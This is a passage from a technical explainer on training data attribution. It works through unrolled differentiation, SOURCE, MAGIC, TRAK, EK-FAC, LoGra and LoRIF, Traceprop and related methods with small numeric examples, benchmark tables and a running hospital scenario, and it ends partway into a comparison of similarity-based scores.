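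Unrolling takes the later steps into account. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates the final parameters with respect to an example's weight. Give example $i$ the weight $1 - u$ whenever it appears, so that $u = 0$ is the original run and $u = 1$ removes the example. With batches of size $B$, and $\delta_t$ for the number of times example $i$ appears in batch $t$, the update is

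$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\Big[\sum_{n \in \text{batch}} g_n(\theta_t) - u\,\delta_t\, g_i(\theta_t)\Big]$$

Differentiating both sides at $u = 0$ gives the earlier recursion for $r_t$, the rate at which the parameters change, but now for individual batches:

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \frac{\eta_t\,\delta_t}{B}\,g_i(\theta_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $t$. The first term carries the effect of earlier steps forward, and the second adds the direct effect of the current one. Starting from $r_0 = 0$ and applying this repeatedly, we get

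$$r_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\eta_t\,\delta_t}{B}\,\big(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}\big)\cdots\big(I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1}\big)\,g_i(\theta_t)$$

The estimated effect of removal on the query's loss is $g_q(\theta_T)\cdot r_T$. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) uses a single term of this sum to estimate the effect of leaving an example out of one particular step, an approximation it credits to Hara and colleagues (2019). TracIn leaves out the product of the later steps' factors and uses the query's gradient at step $t$ instead of at the end of training.

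The regression on the points $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 5)$ shows how much the history of the run can matter. Suppose gradient descent starts from a slope of 0, takes very small steps and stops early, at 1.200. At that slope, the influence function predicts that removing $(1, 1)$ would raise the slope by 0.014. But repeating the run for the same number of steps without that point's gradients gives a slope of 1.195, 0.005 lower. The influence function gets the direction wrong because it uses only the point's gradient at the end of the run, which pulls the slope down towards 1. The point pulled the slope up while it was below 1, which was most of the run. Unrolling includes both effects and predicts a fall of 0.004.

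The obstacle is memory. Applying the chain rule backwards from the query takes the least computation, because one pass covers every training example, but it requires the parameters from every step, in reverse order. For a model with a billion parameters, each set takes up 4 gigabytes, so 10,000 steps would fill 40 terabytes. Ordinary automatic differentiation software stores even more, because it keeps the intermediate results of every operation. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement at terabytes even for training on MNIST. Working forwards avoids storing the run, but requires a separate vector $r_t$, as long as the parameter vector, for each training example.

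Early users of unrolling therefore worked with small networks or unrolled only the last pass through the data, which misses the effect of anything the network learned earlier.

### Dividing the run into segments

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, proposed a cheaper approximation called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. With a constant curvature matrix $\bar H$, the product over the segment's $K$ steps becomes a matrix exponential. By the end of the segment, any shift that existed at its start has been multiplied by

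$$\bar S = \exp(-\eta K \bar H)$$

and example $i$ has added a new shift of

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\,\big(I - \exp(-\eta K \bar H)\big)\,\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g_i$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the example's average gradient in the segment. With three segments, the total is $\bar S_3 \bar S_2\, \bar r_1 + \bar S_3\, \bar r_2 + \bar r_3$.

Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the formula multiplies the gradient by $(1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma})/\sigma$. When the curvature is high, this factor is close to $1/\sigma$, as in an influence function. When the curvature is low, it is close to $\eta K$, because the parameters had only $K$ steps to move. The earlier example had a gradient of $(1, 1)$ and curvatures of 10 and 0.1. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated movement is $(0.1, 6.3)$, leaving out the factor $1/N$. The influence function gave $(0.1, 10)$ without damping and $(0.099,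 5)$ with damping of 0.1. That amount of damping equals $1/(\eta K)$, the value at which, according to Bae and colleagues, a damped influence function behaves much like SOURCE with a single segment. This gives users a reason to choose a particular amount of damping, which they otherwise have to tune by hand.

In the regression that stopped early, more segments make the estimate more accurate:

| Method | Predicted change in slope from removing (1, 1) |
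|---|---|
| Influence function at the finished slope | +0.014 |
| SOURCE, one segment | −0.014 |
| SOURCE, three segments | −0.005 |
| Full unrolling | −0.004 |
| Actual change after repeating the run without the point | −0.005 |

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments for most of their tests, so SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation. Their networks had between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. When each method used a single training run, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score than TracIn, influence functions and activation comparison on every task. When they averaged scores over ten runs, SOURCE still scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10.

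SOURCE had the clearest advantage where the finished parameters are least informative. In one test, the experimenters trained networks for only three passes through data with some wrong labels. SOURCE did best. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better on networks trained for longer. In another test, a network first learned digits rotated by four different angles and then trained only on digits at a fifth. The task was to trace its predictions at the new angle back to the first stage. Influence functions can't separate the stages, so the experimenters had to pool the two datasets when using them. SOURCE used one segment per stage, and its estimates again matched the results of retraining more closely.

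All the methods did much worse when only one example was left out of retraining, even though the experimenters averaged over repeated runs. Random variation between runs may explain much of this, but it is still unclear how accurate SOURCE is for one particular scan.

### Explaining one particular network with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, deal with random variation by changing the question. Let $w$ be a list of weights, one per training example, with 1 for examples in the training set and 0 for those left out. Let $f(w)$ be the query's loss after training with those weights, and $\hat f(w)$ a method's prediction of it. If training is random, the expected squared error has two parts:

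$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]$$

A better method can reduce the first part, the error in predicting the average result. The second part is the variation between training runs, which no method can predict from the data. Suppose the losses from two runs on the same data are 0.8 and 1.2. The best prediction is 1.0, which is still off by 0.2 for each run.

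Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice. They call the resulting problem single-model attribution. For the hospital, the task is to work out what this particular network would have output if the same run had been done without the mislabelled scan. Someone who wants the average over training runs can repeat the procedure with several random seeds and average the results.

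MAGIC computes the derivative of $f$ with respect to every example's weight, without approximating the curvature or skipping steps. It then predicts the effect of any change with a first-order expansion around the original training set:

$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla f(\mathbf{1})\cdot(w - \mathbf{1})$$

To predict the loss without a group of examples, we subtract each example's derivative from the original loss.

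The program starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters and works back one step at a time. At each step, it loads that step's parameters and batch, calculates how much each example in the batch contributed through that step, and converts the gradient into one with respect to the previous step's parameters. Finally, it adds up each example's contributions. The stored state can include Adam's running averages, so the method also accounts for the optimiser.

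REPLAY, an algorithm from Engstrom and colleagues, solves the memory problem. Because training is now deterministic, the program can delete most of the intermediate states and recreate them by running training again from an earlier one. It divides the run into $k$ parts and saves only the state at the start of each. It then divides the last part in the same way, and repeats this until it reaches a short stretch of consecutive states. After working through those states, it deletes them and moves back to the stretch before. The algorithm stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and runs training on the order of $1 + \log_k T$ times. With $T = 1{,}000$ steps and $k = 10$, it stores about 30 states instead of 1,000 and runs training about four times.

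Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images removed, the predicted and actual losses had an average rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, and predicted its loss on exam questions. The correlation there was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, but those of the other methods were so far off that they had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot.

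Part of the gap arises because the earlier methods, an influence function and TRAK, aim to predict the average over many runs, so they can score poorly on a test of one fixed run even when they predict that average well. But the test does show that MAGIC can predict almost perfectly how a particular network would respond to small random deletions from its training data, which no earlier method had done for networks of this size.

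### What the exact derivative requires

The derivative is useful only if it describes what happens when the weights change by more than a tiny amount. Engstrom and colleagues found that derivatives through ordinary training runs were often infinite and generally of little use. They devised a smoothness test that trains a network three times, shifting the training data a little further in the same direction each time. If training is smooth, most parameters keep moving the same way from one run to the next. They made training much smoother for an image network by widening the layers, scaling down the final output and moving a normalisation step ahead of the nonlinear function. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

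Such changes have to come before training, so they don't help with a network that a hospital already uses. Ilyas and Engstrom mention a simpler remedy, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the derivative from there. This leaves out the effect of any data used in those first steps.

The engineer also needs the entire run, including the training data, their exact order and software that reproduces each step, which outsiders rarely have. Each query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For CIFAR-10, this pass took 15 minutes on one processor, and the earlier methods were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. But the earlier methods' running time hardly rises with more queries, while a thousand queries with MAGIC would take more than ten days on the same machine.

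The estimates become less accurate as more data is removed, because the effect of removal stops being linear. The tests also removed random subsets (1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images), so the high correlations are weak evidence about any one image. In the model with two weights, MAGIC would fail like any other form of unrolling, because after a long run the derivative for the second patient is close to zero, however precisely the program computes it.

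### Many queries from a few backward passes

Each backward pass is a linear calculation, so a pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues use this in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (September 2026) to estimate scores for hundreds of queries with fewer passes than queries.

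Suppose two training scans have influences of $(3, 1)$ on one query and $(1, 3)$ on another. A pass that starts from the sum of the two queries' gradients returns $(4, 4)$. The best estimate for each query along this direction is its projection, which is $(2, 2)$ for both, so the pass recovers only what the queries have in common. One extra forward calculation through the training run gives the length of every query's projection at once, without requiring the unknown influence scores. Further passes with different combinations of gradients recover more of each query's influences.

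Chen and colleagues give two rules for choosing the combinations. MAGE uses the main directions along which the queries' gradients vary, and recovers most of the total influence. SPELL rescales the queries so that those with small influence scores count as much as those with large ones. The table gives SPELL's linear datamodeling scores for 500 queries after removing random 1% subsets. The language task uses a 92-million-parameter model fine-tuned on short stories.

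| Task | 50 passes | 100 passes | 500 passes (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Short stories | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

SPELL is better than the alternatives for the same amount of compute. For example, running 50 passes on single CIFAR-10 queries and estimating the other 450 from them gave a score of 0.22, which is less than half the accuracy of running all 500.

The two rules, MAGE and SPELL, have very different strengths because influence varies widely between queries. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, the total size of a query's influence scores ranged over more than eight orders of magnitude. With 500 passes, MAGE scored 0.92 on the quarter of queries with the largest influence and 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest, while SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59. An engineer can tell in advance how unevenly influence is spread across queries, because gradient size ranks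 the queries by influence almost perfectly. MAGE may be enough if she cares about a few queries that depend strongly on the training data, but SPELL is the better choice if every patient's prediction matters equally.

### Influence at different stages of training

TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC all normally report an example's total influence over the run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied how influence changes during training. They trained a small linear network to list the properties of eight plants and animals. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally similar mammals from each other. In the first stage, when the network treated dogs and sparrows simply as animals, the training example for the dog improved its predictions for the sparrow. In the second stage, the same example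 made those predictions worse, because the network now had to learn how birds differ from mammals.

Lee and colleagues measured these changes in three ways: with Bayesian influence functions, with a formula derived for this network, and by retraining without the dog. The three curves had similar shapes. The Bayesian influence functions agreed with retraining partly because the researchers chose the sampling settings that gave the best match, but the formula didn't depend on those settings. They also left the dog out for 100 passes through the data at different points in the run. Leaving it out hurt predictions about the cat most after about 3,000 passes and helped them most after about 6,000.

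Timing also mattered in a language model with three million parameters. For 500 steps, Lee and colleagues multiplied the loss by four on tokens that repeat a pattern from earlier in the same text, such as a surname that has already followed the same first name. Every run used the same starting parameters and data order. When this extra weight began at step 4,000 or 5,000, the model developed the mechanism for continuing such patterns sooner than it did without the extra weight. Applying it in the earliest 500-step windows delayed the mechanism or prevented it from forming properly.

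Adding up influence over the whole run can hide an effect that changes sign. If a scan lowers a query's loss by 0.3 early in training and raises it by 0.3 later, its TracIn score is zero, the same as for a scan that never had any effect. Lee and colleagues accept that the total may still describe the cumulative effect correctly. An engineer who wants to know when the scan had an effect can look at the separate terms. TracIn has one for each checkpoint, SOURCE has one for each segment, and MAGIC calculates each step's contribution to the final prediction before adding them together.

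## Making influence estimates affordable for large language models

One query with MAGIC takes several times as much computation as training the model, which is infeasible for a large language model. Influence functions need only the finished model, but they have two resource requirements that grow with its size.

One obstacle is storing gradients. A gradient has one number per parameter, so at two bytes per number, one example's gradient in a billion-parameter model takes up 2 gigabytes, and a million gradients take up 2 petabytes. An engineer could instead recompute the gradients for each query, but Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that doing this even once for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which already meant millions of dollars.

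The other computational obstacle is inverting the Hessian, the matrix that describes the loss's curvature. For a billion-parameter model, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store. The recursive estimate avoids storing it but can take thousands of steps per query.

### Random projection

A random projection shortens gradients while roughly preserving their dot products. For example, the dot product of $u = (3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 2)$ is 5. Adding each vector's entries gives 4 and 3, whose product is 12. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 2 and −1, whose product is −2. The average of the two products is exactly 5, although each is far from 5 on its own.

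In a space with a billion dimensions, we can't go through every combination of plus and minus signs, but a random sample of $k$ combinations is enough for a good estimate. Let $P$ be a matrix with $k$ rows of independent random entries, each with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. On average $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Pu)\cdot(Pv)\big] = u^\top\,\mathbb{E}[P^\top P]\,v = u\cdot v$$

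With $k = 8{,}192$, each gradient shrinks to 16 kilobytes, and a million of them take up about 16 gigabytes.

For two nearly perpendicular gradients of length 1, the typical error in the dot product is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.011 here, however many parameters the model has. That is small compared with a dot product of 0.5. But in a search over a million unrelated examples, the largest error will be around 0.05, so an example with a weak but real connection to the query may rank below some that have none. Guarantees that cover every pair at once allow even larger errors. Nautiyal (2026) calculates in *Traceprop* that with 4,096 numbers per gradient and 100,000 examples, all the dot products are almost certain to be within about 0.21 of their true values.

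### TRAK

Park and colleagues built TRAK around this kind of projection. The effect of leaving out a training example is easy to estimate for logistic regression, so TRAK approximates the network with a logistic regression model.

They begin by choosing an output that makes this possible. If $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, the output is

$$f = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the usual loss, $-\ln p$, equals $\ln(1 + e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression. They then replace $f$ with a straight-line approximation around the finished parameters. The network now behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of $f$, one gradient per training example.

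This regression has as many inputs as the network has parameters, so the next step is to project each gradient down to a short vector $\phi_i$. Stacking these vectors as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, Park and colleagues adapt a standard formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression:

$$\tau_i(q) = \phi_q^\top\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

This estimate again multiplies similarity by training error, but it computes the similarity with an inverse curvature matrix between the two examples' projections. When each projection has 4,000 numbers, the matrix has 16 million entries and is easy to invert. The original formula also divides by a leverage term, like the correction for linear regression, but the paper drops it because it had little effect on the results.

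The method averages over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce random variation between training runs. Using subsets also helps with duplicates, since some of the networks will have trained on only one of the two copies. Finally, the method shrinks the scores towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero, because most training examples probably have little effect on any one query.

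TRAK with 100 networks was about as good as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks at finding small sets of CIFAR-10 images whose removal would flip a prediction. Several of TRAK's networks can be checkpoints from the same training run. TRAK's linear datamodeling score was 0.355 with 100 checkpoints from 100 separate runs and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five runs.

The scores for individual images are less certain. Among training images with nonzero weight in a datamodel, TRAK's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the datamodel's weights. The correlations for TracIn and ordinary influence functions were much lower, at 0.00 and 0.03 respectively.

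Even five training runs are too many for a large language model, so methods for these models usually work from a single finished model and rely on better curvature estimates or larger projections instead.

### Factored curvature

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the gradients at full length and makes the Hessian smaller. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training.

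Suppose a layer receives the activations $a$ for one token, and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight from input $k$ to output $j$ is then $\delta_j a_k$, so the whole gradient is an outer product, as it was for the last layer. The curvature between two weights is the average of the product of their gradients. K-FAC approximates the average of a product by a product of averages:

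$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_j a_k\,\delta_l a_m] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[\delta_j\delta_l]\;\mathbb{E}[a_k a_m] = S_{jl}\,A_{km}$$

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full block of the Hessian has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. The two matrices $S$ and $A$ have 34 million entries between them. They also make the inverse easy to compute. If we arrange the layer's part of a gradient as a matrix $G$, multiplying it by the inverse Hessian gives $S^{-1} G A^{-1}$.

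K-FAC approximates the curvature by treating different layers as independent and assuming that the size of the activations is unrelated to the size of the output gradients. The second assumption can introduce error. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight and there are two tokens, one with $a = 2$ and $\delta = 1$ and the other with $a = 1$ and $\delta = 2$. The product $\delta^2 a^2$ is 4 for both tokens, so the true curvature is 4. K-FAC multiplies the averages of $a^2$ and $\delta^2$, which are both 2.5, and gets 6.25.

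EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, fixes this error. It uses $A$ and $S$ only to find the main directions of curvature, then measures the average squared gradient along each direction. For the layer above, this adds a third matrix of 16.8 million numbers. To apply the inverse, the program rotates a gradient into these directions, divides each entry by its curvature plus the damping, and rotates the result back.

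The correction also matters because a passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens. The curvature for a passage of $T$ tokens is $T$ times that of one token if the token gradients are independent, and $T^2$ times if they are identical. Real text is somewhere in between, and where it falls depends on the direction. Grosse and colleagues suggest that token gradients may be nearly independent in directions related to grammar, but may not be in directions related to a document's topic. EK-FAC measures the curvature from the summed gradients, so it partly captures these differences.

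Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the recursive estimate and orders of magnitude faster. However, they measured accuracy against the PBRF, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method predicts the results of retraining.

For simplicity, they left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and used only the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tests this shortcut on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters in these layers. The attention layers had 25% of the parameters and contributed 14.5% of the total influence. Leaving them out lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523,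 a noticeable loss, though the paper describes it as not substantial.

EK-FAC still requires computing the training gradients, but many queries can share that computation. A training example's gradient is the same for every query, so the program can compute it once, compare it with hundreds of queries, and discard it. This requires keeping all the query gradients in memory. Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's part of a query gradient to a matrix of rank 32, which reduces storage for the layer above from 16.8 million numbers to about 262,000. The compression hardly changed the influence scores.

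Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, the total score is a sum of one score per layer. It can be divided further by token, so an engineer can see which phrase in a long document produced most of its influence. But a token's gradient reflects the text around it, so the token with the highest score isn't necessarily the one whose deletion would matter most.

### What pre-filtering can miss

Another way to reduce the number of gradients is to compute them only for promising candidates. In some experiments, Grosse and colleagues first ranked passages using a variant of BM25, a standard text-search score based on the words a document shares with the query, with more weight given to rare words. They then computed influence only for the top 10,000 passages.

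The filter makes it hard to tell whether two queries have different lists of influential passages because of a real difference in influence or only a difference in vocabulary. More seriously, it removes passages that express a related idea in different words, which Grosse and colleagues consider some of the most interesting cases.

An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that a word search can miss training examples that affect a model's answers. They fine-tuned a language model with 300 million parameters on short abstracts, each annotated with the facts it states, and then looked for the abstracts behind 50 of the model's correct answers. BM25, a word-search method, was better than TRAK at finding abstracts that state the relevant fact. But when they removed the abstracts TRAK had found and retrained the model, accuracy on those questions fell by 34%, compared with 10% for the abstracts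 BM25 had found. Even removing the abstracts annotated with the fact lowered accuracy by only 12%.

The model may have combined facts from several abstracts. For example, it could infer that the largest pyramid is in Egypt from one abstract that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. It may also have learned from the form of a sentence, so that an abstract about Bulgarians helps it answer a question about Koreans. A word search would probably rank both kinds of abstract low.

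### LoGra, TrackStar and LoRIF

If a hospital expects thousands of queries, it makes more sense to compute every training gradient once and store a projection of each. But the projection matrix can itself be too large to handle easily. For a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, projecting the gradient from 16.8 million numbers down to 4,096 takes a matrix with 69 billion entries.

LoGra, which Choe and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by using the outer product again. It projects the layer's input activations to 64 numbers with one small random matrix and its output gradients to 64 numbers with another, then sums the outer products of these two short vectors over the tokens. This gives a 64 by 64 matrix, or 4,096 numbers, without ever forming the full gradient. The two projection matrices have only 524,000 entries in total. LoGra stores the 4,096 numbers for every example,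 along with an inverse curvature matrix for each layer.

TrackStar (Chang et al., 2024) uses the same two-sided projection but approximates the curvature differently and also normalises the gradients. It is designed to trace facts to the documents that state them.

For both methods, larger projections give more accurate scores but take up more space. LoRIF, from January 2026, compresses the projections further. It approximates each layer's projected gradient, a matrix of size $d_2 \times d_1$, by

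$$\tilde G_i \approx u_i v_i^\top$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ have $c$ columns each. With $c = 1$, the 64 by 64 matrix shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 128. LoRIF also keeps only the $r$ directions in which the training gradients vary most, and treats the curvature in all other directions as equal to the damping. This avoids storing the full curvature matrix, whose size grows with the square of the projection's.

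With $c = 1$, the approximation loses a lot of detail. In GPT2-small it retained only 30% to 38% of each gradient's squared length. But it saves enough space to allow a much larger projection, and for the same storage, enlarging the projection improved accuracy more than raising $c$ did. The table gives results from *LoRIF* for tracing 487 passages to the 233,000 passages GPT2-small was trained on. A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte.

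| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Storage (GiB) | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 | 20 hours |
| Projected gradients without curvature | 0.058 | 575 | 210 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 | 241 seconds |
| LoGra, large projection | 0.312 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| LoGra, medium projection | 0.214 | 144 | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, $c = 32$ | 0.343 | 511 | 287 seconds |
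| LoRIF, $c = 1$ | 0.207 | 17 | 26 seconds |

EK-FAC was the most accurate, so every projection lost some accuracy. EK-FAC was slow because it recomputes the training gradients, whereas LoGra spent 96% of its time reading stored gradients from disk. The poor result without curvature shows that the inverse Hessian is worth computing here.

*LoRIF* also compares the scores with the effects measured in its leave-one-out experiment on GPT2-small. The rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra, which is moderate given that the effects were averaged over 50 repetitions.

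Retraining larger models on many subsets would have taken too much compute, so the experiments used the tail-patch score instead. This score measures how much the probability of a query's text rises after the finished model is trained for one extra step on the query's top-ranked examples. The table shows the results for 1,000 queries on two open models, with 2.2 million and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

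| Model | Method | Tail-patch score | Storage (GiB) | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 0.55% | 1,639 | 782 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, small projection | 0.50% | 81 | 36 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, large projection | 0.99% | 647 | 470 seconds |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 0.18% | 1,815 | 1,088 seconds |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, small projection | 0.26% | 334 | 223 seconds |
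| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, large projection | 0.39% | 1,335 | 844 seconds |

The tail-patch score favours methods that compare gradients, since it measures the effect of a gradient step. It also measures the effect of training on an example again, which may differ from the effect of training on it the first time. On GPT2-small, however, gradient methods with higher tail-patch scores also had higher linear datamodeling scores.

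The query times exclude computing and storing the gradients, which took about 70 hours for the smaller model and 180 to 200 hours for the larger one, even with examples truncated at 1,024 or 512 tokens. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning data. A pretraining corpus can be thousands of times larger, and nobody has yet shown that these methods stay accurate at that scale.

### Saving the gradients during training

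Training already computes the activations and output gradients that these methods need, but then discards them. Traceprop, which Nautiyal released in September 2026, projects and saves them during training, which avoids a separate pass over the data afterwards. It builds its two curvature matrices, similar to those of K-FAC, from the same projected vectors.

Nautiyal measured how much Traceprop and LogIX, the software for LoGra, slowed the fine-tuning of two language models. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. For a model with one billion parameters, Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time, and LogIX added 10.7% when set up to save gradients during training too. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX added 27.0%.

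The two programs were about equally accurate on a very small language model, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.641 and 0.639. On a model with 160 million parameters, no method scored above 0.07, and the retraining results were too noisy for a useful comparison. Nautiyal suggests that a pretrained model has already learned most of what it needs for the task, so no single fine-tuning example matters much.

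Saved gradients are computed when the model trains on each example, as in TracIn, so they can still be large for an example that the model later memorised. But the engineer has to decide to save them before training starts, so a hospital that buys a finished model can't go back and save them.

Nautiyal also tried to find mislabelled examples by measuring each example's influence on itself. Ranking examples by the size of their gradients worked just as well, and ranking them by a TRAK-style score worked slightly worse. The hospital may therefore not need an influence estimate to find the clerk's mistakes.

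### Training on the query instead

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) ask how training on the query's output would change the model's loss on the training examples, rather than the reverse. This avoids computing a gradient for each training example.

Their program makes two copies of the finished model. It trains one for ten steps to make the output more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. In both cases it takes smaller steps for parameters that matter more to the training data, to avoid disturbing the rest of the model. It then runs every training example through both copies and scores each one by the absolute difference between its two losses.

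For small steps, this is close to an influence function. If $F$ is a diagonal approximation to the curvature, the training moves the two copies by about $-\eta F^{-1}g_q$ and $+\eta F^{-1}g_q$. The difference between their losses on example $i$ is then

$$\ell_i(\theta_+) - \ell_i(\theta_-) \approx 2\eta\; g_i^\top F^{-1} g_q$$

which has the same form as the influence formula. The formula is symmetric in the query and the training example, so it doesn't matter which of them we train on. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, however, so the score can't separate proponents from opponents.

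Berdoz and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts and compared methods by a version of the tail-patch score that counts both increases and decreases. With the top ten passages, the probability of a generated sentence changed by an average of 78% for their method, 57% for BM25, and 9% for both TrackStar and random selection. With only the top passage, BM25 did better than their method, with a change of 159% against 134%. Training in both directions worked better than training in only one.

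TrackStar's poor result is surprising given its score on GPT2-small. It may depend on the set-up, since Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar's curvature estimate that adapts to the type of query. They also ran retraining tests on a model trained on old books. For four generated passages, removing the 20 to 100 training passages that their method ranked highest raised the loss more than removing the other methods' choices. This is encouraging, but the test covered only four queries.

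The method doesn't require stored gradients, but each query takes two full passes over the training data. It is therefore suitable for an occasional investigation with a small corpus. Berdoz and colleagues themselves call it impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Which layers to use

Using the gradients of only some layers saves storage and computation. Yeh, Taly and colleagues found that the first layer gave much better influence estimates than the last in a small news classifier. Their explanation was that in some layers the gradients of different examples largely cancel out, so the weights hardly move even though each example's gradient is large.

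Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this advice on four larger language models. They fine-tuned each model on eight language tasks, with some deliberately wrong data mixed in, and scored each training example by its influence on a validation set, using one group of layers at a time. They then removed the 30% of examples that appeared least helpful, retrained, and measured accuracy.

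The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining. In Mistral 7B, the largest model, early and middle attention layers usually gave the best results and the final classification layer gave the worst, with a 10% to 15% difference in accuracy between the best and worst choices. In RoBERTa-Large, the smallest, later attention layers did best. In Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layers did better than removing examples at random. Vitel and Chhabra didn't compare attention layers with multilayer perceptrons, so their results don't show whether Grosse and colleagues were right to use only the multilayer perceptrons.

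How the scores from different layers are combined also matters. Most programs add or average them, so one layer with large numbers can outweigh all the others. Suppose scan $A$ scores −10, +1 and +1 in three layers, and scan $B$ scores −1 in each. By the average, $A$ is more harmful, although its score is positive, meaning helpful, in two of the three layers. Vitel and Chhabra let each layer vote for the examples it ranks as most harmful, once for every validation example that the model gets right. With one vote per layer, $B$ gets two votes and $A$ gets one.

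Voting often improved the results for two of the three influence methods in the main comparison, but made them worse for cosine similarity between gradients. It also changed which layers looked best, so an engineer choosing layers also has to decide how to combine the scores. For TracIn on Mistral, the classification layer ranked 12th among all combinations of layer and method with averaging, and tied for first with voting.

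These experiments measure how well a method finds bad data for a whole validation set. The best layers could be different for one patient's prediction. To test this, the engineer would have to retrain the model without the scans that each choice of layers ranks highest.

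## Activation similarity tested against influence estimates

Activation comparison takes far less computation than gradient methods. According to *LoRIF*, ranking GPT2-small's 233,000 training passages for 487 queries took 0.15 seconds with RepSim and 211 seconds with LoGra, and LoGra's stored gradients filled about 1,700 times as much disk space. Few people would need gradients if the training examples with the closest activations were also the ones that shaped a prediction. Researchers have tested for this overlap in several ways, and the results depend on what they counted as a correct answer.

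### Whether the examples look plausible

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 scores for ranking training examples. Nine measure the similarity of inputs or activations, and five use gradients. The researchers applied the scores to logistic regressions and neural networks for images, text and tables, using three tests that they think any method of explaining predictions by similar cases should at least pass.

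The model randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues devised for heat maps, checks whether a score depends on what the network has learned. Experimenters rank the training examples for a query using the trained network, then again using a network with random parameters. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the score depends little on training and fails the test. Distances between raw inputs fail because they don't involve the network. All five gradient scores passed, as did Euclidean distance and cosine similarity at the last hidden layer. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity failed when computed over all the hidden layers together, probably because the early layers of even an untrained network preserve much of the similarity between inputs.

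The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class the network predicted for the query. A user who sees a dog as the reason for a "cat" prediction may stop trusting the network, even when the prediction is right.

The identical subclass test is harder. The experimenters randomly divide the original classes into two groups, A and B, and train a network to distinguish only A from B. If cats and frogs are both in A, the top-ranked training example for a cat should still be another cat. The labels no longer separate cats from frogs, so a match has to be based on the images. The table gives the share of queries that passed, averaged over the datasets and models.

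| Score | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
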